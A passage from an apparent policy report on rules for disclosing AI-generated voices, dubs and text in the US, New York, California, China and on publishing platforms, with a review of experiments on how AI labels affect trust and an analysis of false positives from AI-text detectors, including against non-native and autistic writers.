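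Callers who use such a voice generally need the called party's prior consent, and the rules are strictest for mobile phones. The Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026) explains that the Act does not restrict recorded calls to residential landlines if they contain no advertising, but prohibits non-emergency recorded calls to mobiles without consent. This hardly matters when a man with motor neurone disease rings his brother, who will not complain, but it is more of a problem when he rings a stranger's mobile about a second-hand wheelchair.

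The FCC acknowledged the problem in August 2024, when it proposed new rules for AI calls. The notice in the Federal Register (2024), the US government's official journal, makes two main proposals. Under the first, a caller using an AI-generated voice would have to say so clearly at the start of each call, and any request for consent to automated calls would have to mention AI. The duty would apply only to outbound calls, so a company's synthetic customer-service agent would not have to announce itself when a customer calls in.

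The second idea is an exemption for people with a speech or hearing disability who use any technology designed to help them communicate by telephone, whether or not it involves AI. They would not need prior consent, and they would not have to follow the Act's rules on identifying the caller. The FCC also mentions these calls as an example of what it might exclude from the new AI disclosure. The notice contains several choices that go further than the European guidelines in protecting the user:

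- Callers would not have to prove a disability. The FCC thought that proof would be burdensome and possibly an invasion of privacy, and saw no evidence of abuse that would justify it.
- There would be no fixed limit on the number of calls, because a limit would force disabled people to count their calls each day and could deprive them of basic telephone service.
- The FCC asked whether tools that detect and block AI voices might also block legitimate calls from people who use voice aids.

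The main limit is that exempt calls could not contain telemarketing or unsolicited advertisements. The Act itself imposes part of this, since the FCC can exempt commercial calls to homes only if they carry no unsolicited advertising. The FCC predicted that most exempt calls would go to friends and family who were expecting them, and the exemption largely overlooks people who use voice aids to earn a living. For example, an estate agent who uses a voice clone to call a homeowner and offer a valuation would fall outside the exemption, while a colleague who dials by hand and speaks aloud could often make the same call without prior consent.

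The Act also poses a technical obstacle, because it allows exemptions for calls to mobiles only if the called party pays nothing, and the FCC has read this to exclude calls that count against someone's monthly allowance. In the notice, the FCC concedes that a disabled caller cannot be expected to know a stranger's phone plan, and asks how to deal with the problem.

The FCC also floated a neater solution, defining "artificial voice" to exclude assistive technology. The estate agent could then make the call on the same terms as the colleague. But the FCC's soundboard and AI rulings both hold that a generated or recorded voice is covered whoever is operating it, so the FCC would have to explain why a typed sentence in a cloned voice differs from a clip chosen by a sales agent. One answer is that the typed sentence is the caller's own speech, composed for that listener, and that someone who types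 one reply at a time cannot use the device to make thousands of calls. The FCC asked how to stop telemarketers from exploiting such a definition.

The proposal has no equivalent exemption for translation. A German speaker who uses a phone's live translation feature to call an American hotel would be making an AI-generated call under the proposed definition and would have to disclose that at the start. Mayor Eric Adams's calls to New Yorkers would have needed the same disclosure.

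The proposal had evidently not become law by May 2026, because the Congressional Research Service said then that a pending bill, the QUIET Act, would create a disclosure duty for robocalls that use AI to emulate a human. The FCC's robocall proposals in 2026 have concentrated on telephone companies. In *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr* (Carr, 2026), the FCC's chairman complains that some providers do too little to vet their customers. In a press release from the same week, the FCC announced plans to remove from American networks carriers that enable illegal robocalls (FCC, 2026). Those measures do not depend on what kind of voice a caller has, and they leave a disabled caller's position under the 1991 Act as uncertain as it was.

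### New York's rule for invented actors

New York's advertising law, in force since 9 June 2026, is much narrower. Cooley's *New York Enacts ‘Synthetic Performer’ Disclosure Law for Advertisements* explains that it covers advertisements containing a "synthetic performer", a digital figure intended to look like a human performer but not recognisable as any identifiable person, rather than the use of AI in general. Figures made with conventional visual effects also count, because the definition includes those made with any "software algorithm". Whoever produces the advertisement must conspicuously disclose the figure if they actually know it is there. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one.

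The law does not apply to audio advertisements or to those that use AI only to translate a human performer's words. It also exempts advertisements for films, games and similar works if the figure appears in the same way in the work. Newspapers, broadcasters and streaming services that carry an advertisement are not liable under the law.

Honest uses of a cloned voice therefore need no notice. If Varley recorded a radio advertisement for a local charity, the audio exemption would cover it, and he is an identifiable person in any case. In a television advertisement he would appear as himself, a human performer with a synthetic voice. A company could also dub an actor's pitch into Spanish in the actor's own cloned voice without a notice, although the EU would probably require a label. The translation exemption covers only AI used "solely" for translation, however. If the software also made the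 actor look ten years younger, the exemption would no longer apply, though the actor would probably still be recognisable and so outside the definition.

The law does less well at separating harmless advertisements from deceptive ones. If an AI-generated woman says a cream cured her eczema, the advertisement must carry a disclosure on television but not on the radio, although listeners rely on her supposed experience just as much. The statute does not define "performer", so an advertisement showing generated extras walking past a shop could also need a disclosure, even though nobody buys anything because they believe the extras are real. The audio exemption probably helps disabled speakers only by accident, since the definition concerns visual performance and a general duty for audio would have covered every advertisement with a synthetic narrator.

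Cooley says the law could face challenges under the First Amendment, which protects free speech, and federal opposition to state AI laws. Its narrowness should help it in court, because a state can more easily justify requiring notice of an invented person than notice on anything made or edited with a computer.

### California and China

California's AI Transparency Act has no special exception for assistive speech, but its design makes one less necessary. It covers images, video and audio, but not text, from generative systems with more than a million monthly users. Providers must embed a hidden disclosure and offer users the option of a visible or audible one. Someone who speaks through a large company's voice clone would have a hidden mark in the audio but would not have to announce it. A small firm that makes only speech aids would usually have too few users to be covered. WITNESS favours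 the Act over India's rules partly because the Act requires provenance data to follow an established industry standard.

China's labelling measures, which took effect in September 2025, require hidden labels in a file's metadata, and visible or audible ones for services that could mislead the public, including voice imitation. They make no exception for disabled speakers. But a provider may supply content without the visible or audible label if a user asks for it, as long as the provider explains the user's own labelling duties and logs the request. A person with a voice aid could therefore avoid an announcement before every sentence, though only by leaving a record and giving up some privacy. Alimardani and colleagues point out that real-name registration and log retention give the Chinese authorities a direct path from a piece of content to the person behind it.

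### Assisted and generated: the private rules

Companies that publish other people's work have set their own rules on AI-generated content, which apply to many writers whom no law covers. They revise these rules often, so the details may have changed since the main distinctions took shape in 2023 and 2024.

Amazon introduced disclosure rules for Kindle Direct Publishing, its book self-publishing service, in September 2023. The rules classify text, images and translations created by an AI tool as AI-generated, even if the author edited them heavily. Work that the author created and then refined, corrected or checked with AI counts as AI-assisted. Authors had to declare AI-generated content to Amazon but not AI-assisted content, and Amazon did not initially pass the declaration on to readers.

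The test therefore depends on who produced the first draft, which sometimes gives odd results. A novelist who writes a book in Polish over five years and has a model translate it must declare the English edition as AI-generated. Another author who writes a dull first draft and has a model polish every sentence need not declare anything, although the model may have shaped more of the final meaning. The European Commission, by contrast, exempted text translation along with spelling correction. Amazon's position is easier to defend for books than for letters, because readers of a translated novel pay partly for the quality of the prose.

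YouTube's March 2024 rule concerned realism more than authorship. Creators had to disclose altered or synthetic material that viewers could mistake for a real person, place or event, but not help with scripts, ideas or automatic captions. A fully machine-written script read aloud by its presenter therefore needed no notice. Translated subtitles are close to captions, while a dub in the speaker's cloned voice is closer to the realistic material the rule was meant to cover. When YouTube expanded its automatic dubbing later that year, it marked the new soundtracks as auto-dubbed. That notice is more informative than a general AI label because viewers learn from it what the software did.

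Springer Nature, a publisher of scientific journals, exempts "AI-assisted copy editing". This covers improvements to the readability, style, grammar and tone of human-written text, but not autonomous content creation. The authors must agree that the edits reflect their original work, and a human must be accountable for the final version. The definition does not mention translation, so a researcher who drafts in Korean cannot tell from it whether to declare an AI translation. Of the private rules, this one is closest to the accountability condition in the working test of legitimacy, because authors must confirm that the text still says what they meant. They can honestly confirm this for a polished paper, and for a translated one if they read English well enough to check it.

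The outcomes for the three cases vary more with the purpose of each rule than with the risk that anyone will be deceived.

| | India, 2026 rules | US telephone proposal, 2024 | New York advertising law | Amazon's book rules, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varley's cloned voice | A clip on a platform probably needs a label; the accessibility exclusion fits poorly | Exempt from consent if the call contains no advertising | No disclosure | Not covered, because the rules concern text, images and translations |
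| Dubbed speech | Subtitles are exempt; a new soundtrack may need a label | Disclosure at the start if a caller plays or speaks it on an outbound call | Exempt if AI only translates a human performer | A book translated by AI counts as AI-generated |
| Tenant's letter | Outside the definition, unless it is a false document | Outside, unless sent as an autodialled text message | Not covered | In a book, corrected text would be AI-assisted and a full draft AI-generated |

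## What visible labels do to honest content

Most of the rules described so far lead to a label that people see or hear. An "AI-generated" label describes only where content came from, so in principle it should not count against honest content. Researchers have tested this by showing people the same material with and without a label. Their results depend on whether they measure belief in the content, trust in its author, or judgement of unlabelled content nearby.

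### Belief in the content

*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two online experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Labeling a news headline as AI-generated lowered its perceived accuracy and people's willingness to share it, whether the headline was true or false and whether a human or a model had written it. Participants took the label to mean that AI had done the whole job, not that the headline was false. For honest content, the assumption that AI did everything is often wrong.

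Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, tested a label on 3,861 British respondents from a survey panel recruited from randomly drawn addresses. This sample represents the public better than the volunteers used in most earlier experiments. In mid-2024 each respondent read a short article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. For about half of them, the article ended with an "AI" icon and a sentence crediting ChatGPT with the report. The label lowered perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale, about 4% of the scale's range. It also slightly lowered interest in the policy, but did not detectably change support for it or general concern about misinformation.

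The label did less damage among the half of respondents who had first read a short explanation of generative AI. The estimates imply a loss of roughly 0.08 points in that group, compared with 0.24 among people who had read no explanation. When the researchers asked the first group how much they had heard about generative AI, 53% said a small amount or less, or were unsure. Part of the penalty may therefore have come from unfamiliarity, in which case it is probably smaller now.

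*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) measured persuasion directly. In July 2024, 1,601 Americans rated their support for one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes, before and after reading a persuasive message by GPT-4o. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author.

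The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label changed that by only 0.11 points compared with no label (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96), although nearly 95% of the people who saw the label believed it. Ratings of accuracy and willingness to share did not differ significantly either. Older participants were a partial exception, because the message persuaded them about three points less when it was labeled as written by an AI rather than a human expert.

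The two studies agree on policy support. Wang and colleagues suggest that support rests on settled political views that a single article will not shift. That cannot explain the American result, because those participants changed their views despite the label. A better explanation is that readers can weigh an argument's reasons without knowing who wrote it, while a news report contains fewer reasons to weigh. The basic income article described a Welsh trial paying 500 people £1,600 a month, and readers who could not check that had to rely on whoever reported it.

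The accuracy ratings are harder to reconcile. One possible reason for the difference is that "an expert AI model" sounds more flattering than "ChatGPT". Another is that the paid survey-takers Gallegos and colleagues recruited on Prolific probably knew more about AI than the British public did. Sample size is probably not the main reason, since the American study had a good chance of detecting a three-point difference in support.

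These results suggest that a visible label makes an honest author slightly less credible but need not weaken a good argument. The loss of credibility matters more when readers have to take facts on trust, as with a council's notice about contaminated water.

### "AI-generated" and "misleading"

Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, compared process labels such as "AI-generated" with harm labels such as "False". Each of 7,579 Americans saw one social media post containing an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as misleading. Some saw a small banner below the image, and others did not. The researchers report effects in standard deviations (SD), which express a change relative to how much people's answers vary. An effect of 0.2 SD is conventionally considered small.

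| Label | Experiment | Change in belief in the post's claim |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | October 2023 | −0.14 SD |
| False | October 2023 | −0.23 SD |
| Manipulated | October 2023 | −0.27 SD |
| Altered, and could mislead people | December 2023 | −0.28 SD |
| AI-generated, and could mislead people | December 2023 | −0.34 SD |

The plain "AI-generated" label lowered belief but had no detectable effect on people's willingness to share the post. In the October experiment, the other labels reduced sharing as well. Participants found labels that mentioned AI most useful for understanding how the image was made. But on average they rated every label, including those that only described how the image was made, at least somewhat helpful for judging whether the content was true.

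That inference led people to the right answer in these experiments because every image was misleading. Wittenberg and colleagues acknowledge that much AI-generated content is meant for entertainment or creative expression, and they call for tests on content that does not mislead.

In April 2025, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (*Implied Authenticity Effect?*) showed 877 German Instagram users twelve posts, half with real photographs and half with images that AI had generated or altered. Participants judged whether the event in each image had really happened. One group saw "AI-generated" on three of the six AI images, another saw "Misleading" instead, and a third saw no labels. The two labels lowered perceived authenticity by about the same amount, 0.27 and 0.28 SD respectively.

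One reason may be that both labels came with a line saying the post contained AI-generated media, and the "Misleading" version only added that it might mislead. The experiment therefore couldn't fully separate the effect of a warning from that of a description. The drop is reasonable, since a generated picture of a boxer holding a flag is poor evidence that he held one. People go wrong when doubt about the picture makes them doubt a true statement beside it.

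### Trust in the author

The evidence about authors is less reassuring for honest users. Schilke and Reimann ran 13 preregistered experiments with more than 3,000 participants on the effects of disclosing AI use. Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, reports that disclosure reduced trust because people saw the work as less legitimate, whether or not they already suspected AI use. *Unspectacular Feed* reports that trust fell under both voluntary and mandatory disclosure, so a legal duty to disclose does not protect people who comply from this loss. *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026) notes that the loss was smaller among people with a favourable view of AI.

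In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2026) asked 261 people, recruited through a Japanese crowdsourcing site, to read four texts each and rate the fictitious author. The researchers then told them what share of the text AI had supposedly generated or edited, from 0% to 100%, highlighted those sentences and asked for new ratings. Ratings of the author's trustworthiness, caring, competence and likability fell further as the stated share rose. GPT-4o had written every text, so differences in quality cannot explain the pattern.

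Ratings fell most for writing that maintains a relationship, such as a thank-you letter or a letter to a friend in hospital. These texts lost about two more points than purely descriptive ones on a trust score with a 36-point range, and nearly four more on a likability score with a 42-point range. One reader of the hospital letter commented, "I just wanted some words of encouragement in their own voice." Another reader, told that AI had contributed 10% of an apology, questioned whether any of it was sincere. A reader of instructions for industrial equipment, also told 10%, assumed that AI had filled a few gaps and did not change the rating.

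The method may exaggerate these losses. Participants rated the same author twice within minutes, with the disclosure in between, which encourages them to revise their answers. A reader who sees a notice before starting a letter has no first impression to correct. The percentage also counts the sentences AI wrote rather than the decisions the author made, so the tenant's letter translated from Polish would count as 100% AI.

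A longer explanation may not help. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026), 40 people read political and lifestyle news in a laboratory with no disclosure, one line about AI use, or a detailed statement. The detailed statement described what AI had done, said that a human had reviewed the article, and gave an address for reporting errors. Only this version lowered trust scores and willingness to subscribe. Under EU law, human review can remove the need for a label on published text, but telling readers about the review did not prevent these declines.

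Both kinds of disclosure led participants to check the article's source more often, and the detailed one had the larger effect. That is not a bad outcome for an honest publisher, because readers who check will find that the article holds up. But the study had only 40 participants, and they were judging a fictional news outlet. Readers may react differently to a newspaper they have known for years.

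Authors who don't label their work can still be accused of using AI. Dibia examined 863 critical reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers and found that 4.4% alleged AI authorship, with a rate of 5.7% for gardening books. Akpinar and colleagues asked 69 people with machine-learning expertise to assess research abstracts. The readers could not reliably identify AI involvement, but their beliefs about authorship still affected their ratings. They gave the best ratings to abstracts that a human had written and a model had revised.

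The penalty may depend on AI use being unusual. Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026), in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, describe an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which attributing human-written Airbnb profiles to AI lowered trust only when participants thought they were seeing a mixture of human and AI profiles. Readers mostly face a mixture now, but if almost everyone eventually drafts letters with a model, a disclosure may no longer set the author apart.

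### Unlabelled content nearby

A label can also change how people judge unlabeled content. In 2020 Pennycook and colleagues described this "implied truth effect" in experiments with fact-checkers' warnings. If a platform puts warnings on some false headlines, readers may assume that the headlines without warnings have passed a check. Pawelczyk and colleagues report that in the first experiment, warnings lowered belief in flagged headlines by about 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1 and raised belief in unflagged ones by about 0.011. Adding "verified" labels to some headlines counteracted the effect, presumably because a missing warning no longer looked like approval.

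Pawelczyk and colleagues found a similar effect with AI labels. People who had seen labels rated unlabelled images 0.057 SD more authentic, about a fifth the size of the direct effect. The increase was statistically significant for real photographs, which viewers are right to believe. It was smaller and not significant for AI images that had no label, though the study was too small to establish that the two increases differ.

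*That's another doom I haven't thought about*, which *Unspectacular Feed* cites on false reassurance, went further by separating the image from the claim. In April 2025, 1,354 people, about half from the EU and half from the United States, each judged 24 social media posts. Each post paired a human-made or AI-generated image with a true or false claim. The control group saw no labels. The second group saw "AI-Generated" on every AI image, and the third group saw the same label but with a third of the images mislabelled. The table compares both label groups with the control group.

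| | True claim | False claim |
|---|---|---|
| **AI-generated image** | Fewer people believed it | More people rejected it |
| **Human-made image** | No clear change | More people believed it |

One of the true claims was that Lady Gaga would appear in the second season of the series *Wednesday*. The label concerned the picture, but participants extended their doubt to the news. When false claims appeared beside human-made images, the lack of a label may have reassured people, or labels on other images may have distracted them from older tricks such as misleading captions.

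The effects were small. When an AI image accompanied a false claim, people correctly rejected the claim 84.9% of the time with a label and 82.1% without one. Across all the posts, people in the label groups were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones, a barely statistically significant difference. The researchers found too few real posts that paired true claims with AI images, so they rewrote captions to get enough. Altay and Gilardi found no such spillover for headlines, so it may be limited to images.

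People also kept relying on labels when some were wrong, so a mistaken label can do as much damage as a correct one. Even among participants who saw only correct labels, 48.9% thought that some human-made images had been wrongly labelled.

Spillover matters most when labelling is patchy, as it is on the main platforms. *Unspectacular Feed* cites an audit of Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube by Rijsbosch and colleagues, in which only 61% of test uploads carrying standard AI signals received a label. An honest dub made with a tool that adds those signals may therefore be labelled while a falsely captioned photograph beside it is not. The experiments suggest that viewers will trust the dub slightly too little and the photograph slightly too much.

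### The voice, the dub and the letter

None of these experiments tested a voice aid or a spoken notice, so applying their results to Nick Varley requires inference. The most likely misunderstanding is the one Altay and Gilardi identified. Listeners told that AI generated a speech may conclude that it also wrote the words, when Varley wrote all of them. A more specific notice might prevent this, such as "This is a synthetic copy of the speaker's own voice, and the words are his."

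Giving the reason might help too. *Unspectacular Feed* describes a study by Li and Lu in which people responded better to AI-generated news images when the publisher explained that the images protected someone's privacy than when it cited cost or gave a bare disclaimer. A label for a voice aid could similarly mention the speaker's illness. That might win listeners over, but speakers would have to publicise their medical condition to be believed.

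A fairly cheap experiment could settle some of this. Researchers could play the same council speech with no notice, with the short disclaimer in the EU's code, and with a notice stating who chose the words, then ask listeners who wrote the speech, whether it was accurate and whether they trusted the speaker. Some of the listeners should already know the speaker, since people who have worked with Varley for years may ignore a notice that would affect a stranger. Reminders during a long interview would need a separate test, because most of the experiments showed each item only once.

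Mitrevska and colleagues' own experiment is weakly reassuring. They recorded the brain activity and eye movements of 30 people looking at real and generated faces labelled "Made with AI", "Made by a human" or not at all. Labels attracted early attention and changed how people looked at the faces, but did not change the brain signal associated with emotional engagement. If voices work the same way, a notice might make listeners more alert without making them feel less for the speaker, but a study of 30 people looking at strangers' faces cannot establish that.

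A label on a dubbed speech can correct the impression that the speaker knows the viewers' language, and some extra doubt about the translation is justified. The source-checking that Prajod and colleagues observed would be useful if the label linked to the original recording. But viewers of a dubbed lecture may also start to doubt its facts, even though the software did not supply them. YouTube's more specific "auto-dubbed" notice should cause less of this doubt than "AI-generated", but these studies did not compare the two labels.

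The tenant's letter has the most relevant evidence. The laws described earlier do not require a notice on a private letter, so the tenants who risk losing trust are those who volunteer the information or whose landlords find out. A complaint about a leaking roof is closer to the persuasive texts in Nakano and colleagues' experiment than to the letters between friends. Trust in people who wrote persuasive texts fell about as far as trust in those who wrote descriptive ones, and a landlord is unlikely to mind that a complaint lacks warmth. The greater risk is that the landlord decides the tenant does not understand or mean the threat to withhold rent. A precise statement such as "I wrote this in Polish and used software to translate it" might avoid that, though the experiments did not test such wording.

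The trust penalty also gives honest people a reason not to disclose AI use. *Unspectacular Feed* includes an interview with a creator who used AI to adapt magazine images to a page layout. The creator considered this a minor adjustment and had not disclosed it for fear that viewers would assume the whole post was AI-generated and scroll past. Creators who intend to deceive have even less reason to disclose.

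### Wanting to know anyway

People can accept all of this and still want to know where content came from, even when nothing in it is false, and survey evidence shows that many do. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, 75.7% of participants who had seen labels wanted them on real social media platforms, and 13.5% did not. Most also thought the labels had influenced their judgements. About two-thirds of Prajod and colleagues' participants preferred the detailed disclosure, the version that lowered trust.

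These preferences are not irrational. People may want to know the origin because it changes their opinion of the content, so a fall in trust is not always a harm. Some viewers interviewed in *Unspectacular Feed* preferred human illustrators or worried about artists' livelihoods. Much of what a letter to a friend in hospital conveys is the time the writer spent on it. A friend who takes comfort in that effort is relying on it, so the letter's origin matters for the same reason as a graded essay's.

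The 75.7% figure comes from a question about labels on images like the ones participants had just seen in a task about spotting false claims on social media. It does not show that the public wants an announcement before a disabled person speaks, or a notice on a letter about a roof. The 18 people in the same project's focus groups mostly welcomed labels, but some questioned the rules on what should carry one.

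A listener's curiosity also has to be weighed against the speaker's privacy. In Prajod and colleagues' study, most participants who preferred a one-line notice wanted the details available on request. That would suit a dubbed video, where a viewer could click through to the original recording and a transcript. It suits a voice aid less well, because the details would concern the speaker's health.

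## Detectors and false accusations

Unlike labels and marks, detectors work without anyone's cooperation. India now relies on them to check what uploaders declare. Most evidence about their errors comes from education, where a wrong result can put a misconduct finding on a person's record.

### From words to a score

The simplest text detectors measure how predictable the writing is. A language model goes through the text and calculates how probable each word was, given the words before it. Perplexity combines these probabilities into one number:

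perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

Here N is the number of words and pᵢ is the probability of the i-th word. If the model gave every word a probability of one in 20, the perplexity would be 20. After "The landlord still hasn't repaired the", the word "gargoyle" is less likely than "roof", so it gives the sentence a higher perplexity. Language models tend to choose likely words, so these detectors treat low perplexity as a sign of AI. Some also look for low burstiness, meaning little variation in sentence length and structure.

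People write predictable prose too, and newer methods try to correct for this. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, sort detectors into those that use raw word statistics, "zero-shot" detectors, which use language models to make more elaborate comparisons, and classifiers, which learn from large collections of human and AI text. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) describes several examples. Fast-DetectGPT, a zero-shot method, generates many altered versions of a passage and compares their probabilities with the original's. Binoculars compares the predictions of two language models. Pangram is a commercial classifier whose developers retrain it on the hardest examples. GPTZero, also commercial, classifies a document sentence by sentence.

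A plagiarism checker can show the source that a student copied. A detector returns only a verdict and a score, as Chambers and Kelley (2026) point out in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, so an accused student has no specific evidence to rebut.

A detector's score usually runs from 0 to 1, and someone has to choose the threshold at which a text counts as AI-generated. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) define the false-positive rate as the share of human texts that reach the threshold and the false-negative rate as the share of AI texts that fall below it. Raising the threshold reduces false accusations but lets more AI text through. They propose that an institution start with a policy cap, the highest false-positive rate it will tolerate. It can then set each detector's threshold to meet the cap and compare how much AI text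 the detectors catch.

### How many flagged essays are innocent

Suppose a university receives 1,000 essays, 200 of them written by AI, and its detector catches 90% of those. The number of innocent students it also flags depends on its false-positive rate.

| | 1% false-positive rate | 10% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| AI essays flagged | 180 | 180 |
| Human essays flagged | 8 | 80 |
| All essays flagged | 188 | 260 |
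| Innocent share of flagged essays | 4% | 31% |

If a detector has a false positive rate of 1% for most writers and 10% for one group, a flag is about seven times as likely to be wrong for a member of that group, but the person judging the case sees only the flag.

In general, if AI wrote a share p of the essays, the detector catches a share d of those, and its false-positive rate is f, then:

innocent share of flagged essays = f(1 − p) / (f(1 − p) + dp)

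The share of flagged students who are innocent depends heavily on p, the share of essays written by AI. If AI wrote only 20 of the 1,000 essays, a detector with a 1% false-positive rate flags 18 of them and about 10 human ones, so more than a third of the flagged students are innocent. In their *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024), Pangram's developers similarly argued that most flags from a competitor, Originality, would be wrong where most documents are human, because they put its false-positive rate at 9.24%.

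A student's risk of a false flag also grows with each essay. If a detector has a 1% false positive rate and its errors are independent, a student who submits ten essays has a nearly 10% chance of at least one false flag. The errors probably aren't independent, because a student with an unusual style brings it to every essay. Fewer students are then falsely flagged, but those who are tend to be flagged repeatedly, and a panel may mistake the second flag for confirmation of the first.

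A policy that caps only the average false-positive rate can still leave a small group of honest students facing a much higher rate. Suppose 950 of 1,000 honest students face a false-positive rate of 0.2% and the other 50 face a rate of 6%. The detector would flag about five of the 1,000, which satisfies a cap of 0.5%, but about three of those five would come from the group of 50.

### Non-native writers

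The best-known evidence that detectors misjudge some groups of writers more than others is a 2023 study by Liang and colleagues, who ran seven detectors on essays written for TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language. The detectors misclassified more than half of these essays as AI-generated but were nearly perfect on essays by American eighth-graders, according to *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025). *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) notes that Chinese students wrote the TOEFL essays and that one detector flagged almost 98% of them.

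The TOEFL essays that every detector wrongly flagged as AI-generated had unusually low perplexity, probably because writers with a limited vocabulary use common words. When the researchers had ChatGPT make the word choices sound more native, the detectors flagged the essays less often. A student could therefore have lowered the risk of a false accusation by using ChatGPT. According to Chambers and Kelley, Turnitin, which sells a detector to universities, replied that its product treated non-native writers significantly worse only on texts under 300 words.

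The leading commercial detectors now do far better than the detectors in those 2023 results. Jabarian and Imas tested three of them (Pangram, GPTZero and Originality) and the open-source classifier RoBERTa on 1,992 human passages from before 2020 and on AI versions of the same passages by four models current in 2025. The passages included news, blogs, reviews, novels and CVs. Pangram's false-positive rate was below 1% in every genre and zero on the longest texts. GPTZero and Originality stayed at or below 1% on medium and long passages and below 3% on short ones. RoBERTa flagged between 31% and 78% of human passages, depending on the genre. Pangram was the only detector to keep false positives within a 0.5% cap while still catching nearly all the AI text.

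*Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found no false positives from Pangram or GPTZero on 200 human texts, although a sample of that size cannot rule out a true rate of about 1.5%. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) is closer to the university case because it used real application essays from before ChatGPT. Both detectors rarely labeled these essays "AI", but the false positive rates were much higher when the researchers also counted "mixed" labels as AI use, and higher still when they considered all of an applicant's essays together.

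These results justify no longer using the 2023 figures to describe Pangram or GPTZero, but they leave some doubt about non-native students. Jabarian and Imas tested no student essays. They also chose their main thresholds on the same texts they used to measure the errors, which makes every detector look better. A university that buys a different detector, or a student who uses a free one, may get much worse results.

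Park and colleagues ran 13 freely available detectors on 135,389 manuscripts by non-native English speakers from a professional editing service, testing each manuscript before and after human editing. On manuscripts from before ChatGPT, the false-positive rate was 0.0% for Binoculars, 25.2% for Fast-DetectGPT, 88.3% for a classifier called RADAR and 100% for one of the simple statistical methods. These figures don't measure bias against non-native speakers, because a detector that flags every document at its default setting is useless for any writer, and the study had no manuscripts by native speakers for comparison.

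Its most useful finding is that the same human corrections raised Fast-DetectGPT's false-positive rate to 31.6% and cut that of another detector, MAGE, from 16.7% to 7.6%. The author and the argument had not changed, so the detectors were responding to style. One of the researchers works for Wordvice, the company that did the editing, but it is hard to see how that would have moved the two rates in opposite directions.

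The pattern among non-native writers does not hold in every language. *Different Time, Different Language* (2026) found that essays by non-native writers of Czech are on average less predictable than essays by native writers. A detector that relies on perplexity should therefore be less likely to flag the non-native essays.

### Neurodivergent writers

Autistic writers have complained that detectors and teachers mistake their prose for a machine's, often because it is formal or repetitive. Chambers and Kelley wrote that nobody had formally investigated the claim before them, and the evidence is still thin. They ran a detector on about 60,000 Reddit posts, some from forums for autistic people and the rest from general forums with similar first-person stories. It flagged 1.9% of posts from the autism forums and 1.5% of the others. When they cut every post to 300 words, the figures were 1.7%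 and 1.2%.

Once Chambers and Kelley controlled for features such as sentence length, the odds of a flag were 25% higher for posts from the autism forums in the first test and 50% higher in the second. The difference is statistically significant but small in absolute terms, about four or five extra flags per 1,000 posts. Forum membership is also a rough stand-in for a diagnosis, as they acknowledge. The larger problem is that OpenAI released the detector in 2019 to recognise text from GPT-2, so the result may not carry over to detectors a university would buy today.

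The cause is unclear too. Posts from the autism forums had slightly higher perplexity and burstiness than the others, which should have made them look more human, so the detector was not responding to the feature that explained the TOEFL results. *BAID* (2025), a benchmark for bias in detectors, covers seven dimensions, including age, dialect and formality, but omits disability.

People who write with communication aids may face a different risk, because each word-prediction suggestion they accept makes the text more predictable. A perplexity-based detector could flag a message whose content came entirely from the user. If the aid had instead expanded three words into a paragraph, the flag would be technically correct, although the user might have had no faster way to write.

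### When the flag is correct

Even a detector that never flagged human writing would not show a teacher how a student had used AI. Most universities that allow some use of AI distinguish between improving one's own text and having a model write it. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) tested whether detectors can make the same distinction. They had the model Gemini 3 Flash either polish each of 642 published research abstracts or write a new one from the body of the article. This table gives the share that each detector flagged.

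| Text | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstract, 2013–15 | 0% | 0% |
| Original abstract, 2023–25 | 15% | 9% |
| Polished by the model, 2013–15 | 64% | 38% |
| Polished by the model, 2023–25 | 80% | 49% |
| Newly written by the model, 2013–15 | 97% | 84% |
| Newly written by the model, 2023–25 | 97% | 85% |

Suppose 500 of 1,000 students write without AI, 300 use it to polish their own drafts and 200 have a model write the essay. At the 2013–15 rates, Pangram would flag no one in the first group, about 193 in the second and about 195 in the third. About half of the flagged students would have written their own drafts, even though the detector was right that they had used AI.

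The polishing in this experiment was fairly heavy, so the example is somewhat unfair to the detectors. The prompt asked the model to improve the prose and make at least some changes, which allowed much more than correcting grammar. Some universities would forbid such editing. Karr and colleagues tested published abstracts rather than student essays, and they did not test translation. A fully translated essay, in which the model chose every word, seems likely to score at least as high as a polished one.

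Jabarian and Imas suggest that a strict cap on false positives would help, since a detector with a high threshold would be unlikely to flag light help from a tool such as Grammarly. Karr and colleagues' figures give little support for such a cap when the rewriting is heavier. Raising Pangram's threshold from 0.4 to 0.6 reduced the share of polished recent abstracts it flagged only from 85% to 80%. Polished and machine-written text mostly score close together, near the top of the scale. A detector's score, like a watermark score, reflects who chose the wording rather than who supplied the ideas.

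GPTZero already returns a "mixed" label, but those labels raised the false-positive rate on the admissions essays. The label looks like the natural solution for students who got some help, but it also wrongly flags more students who wrote without help.

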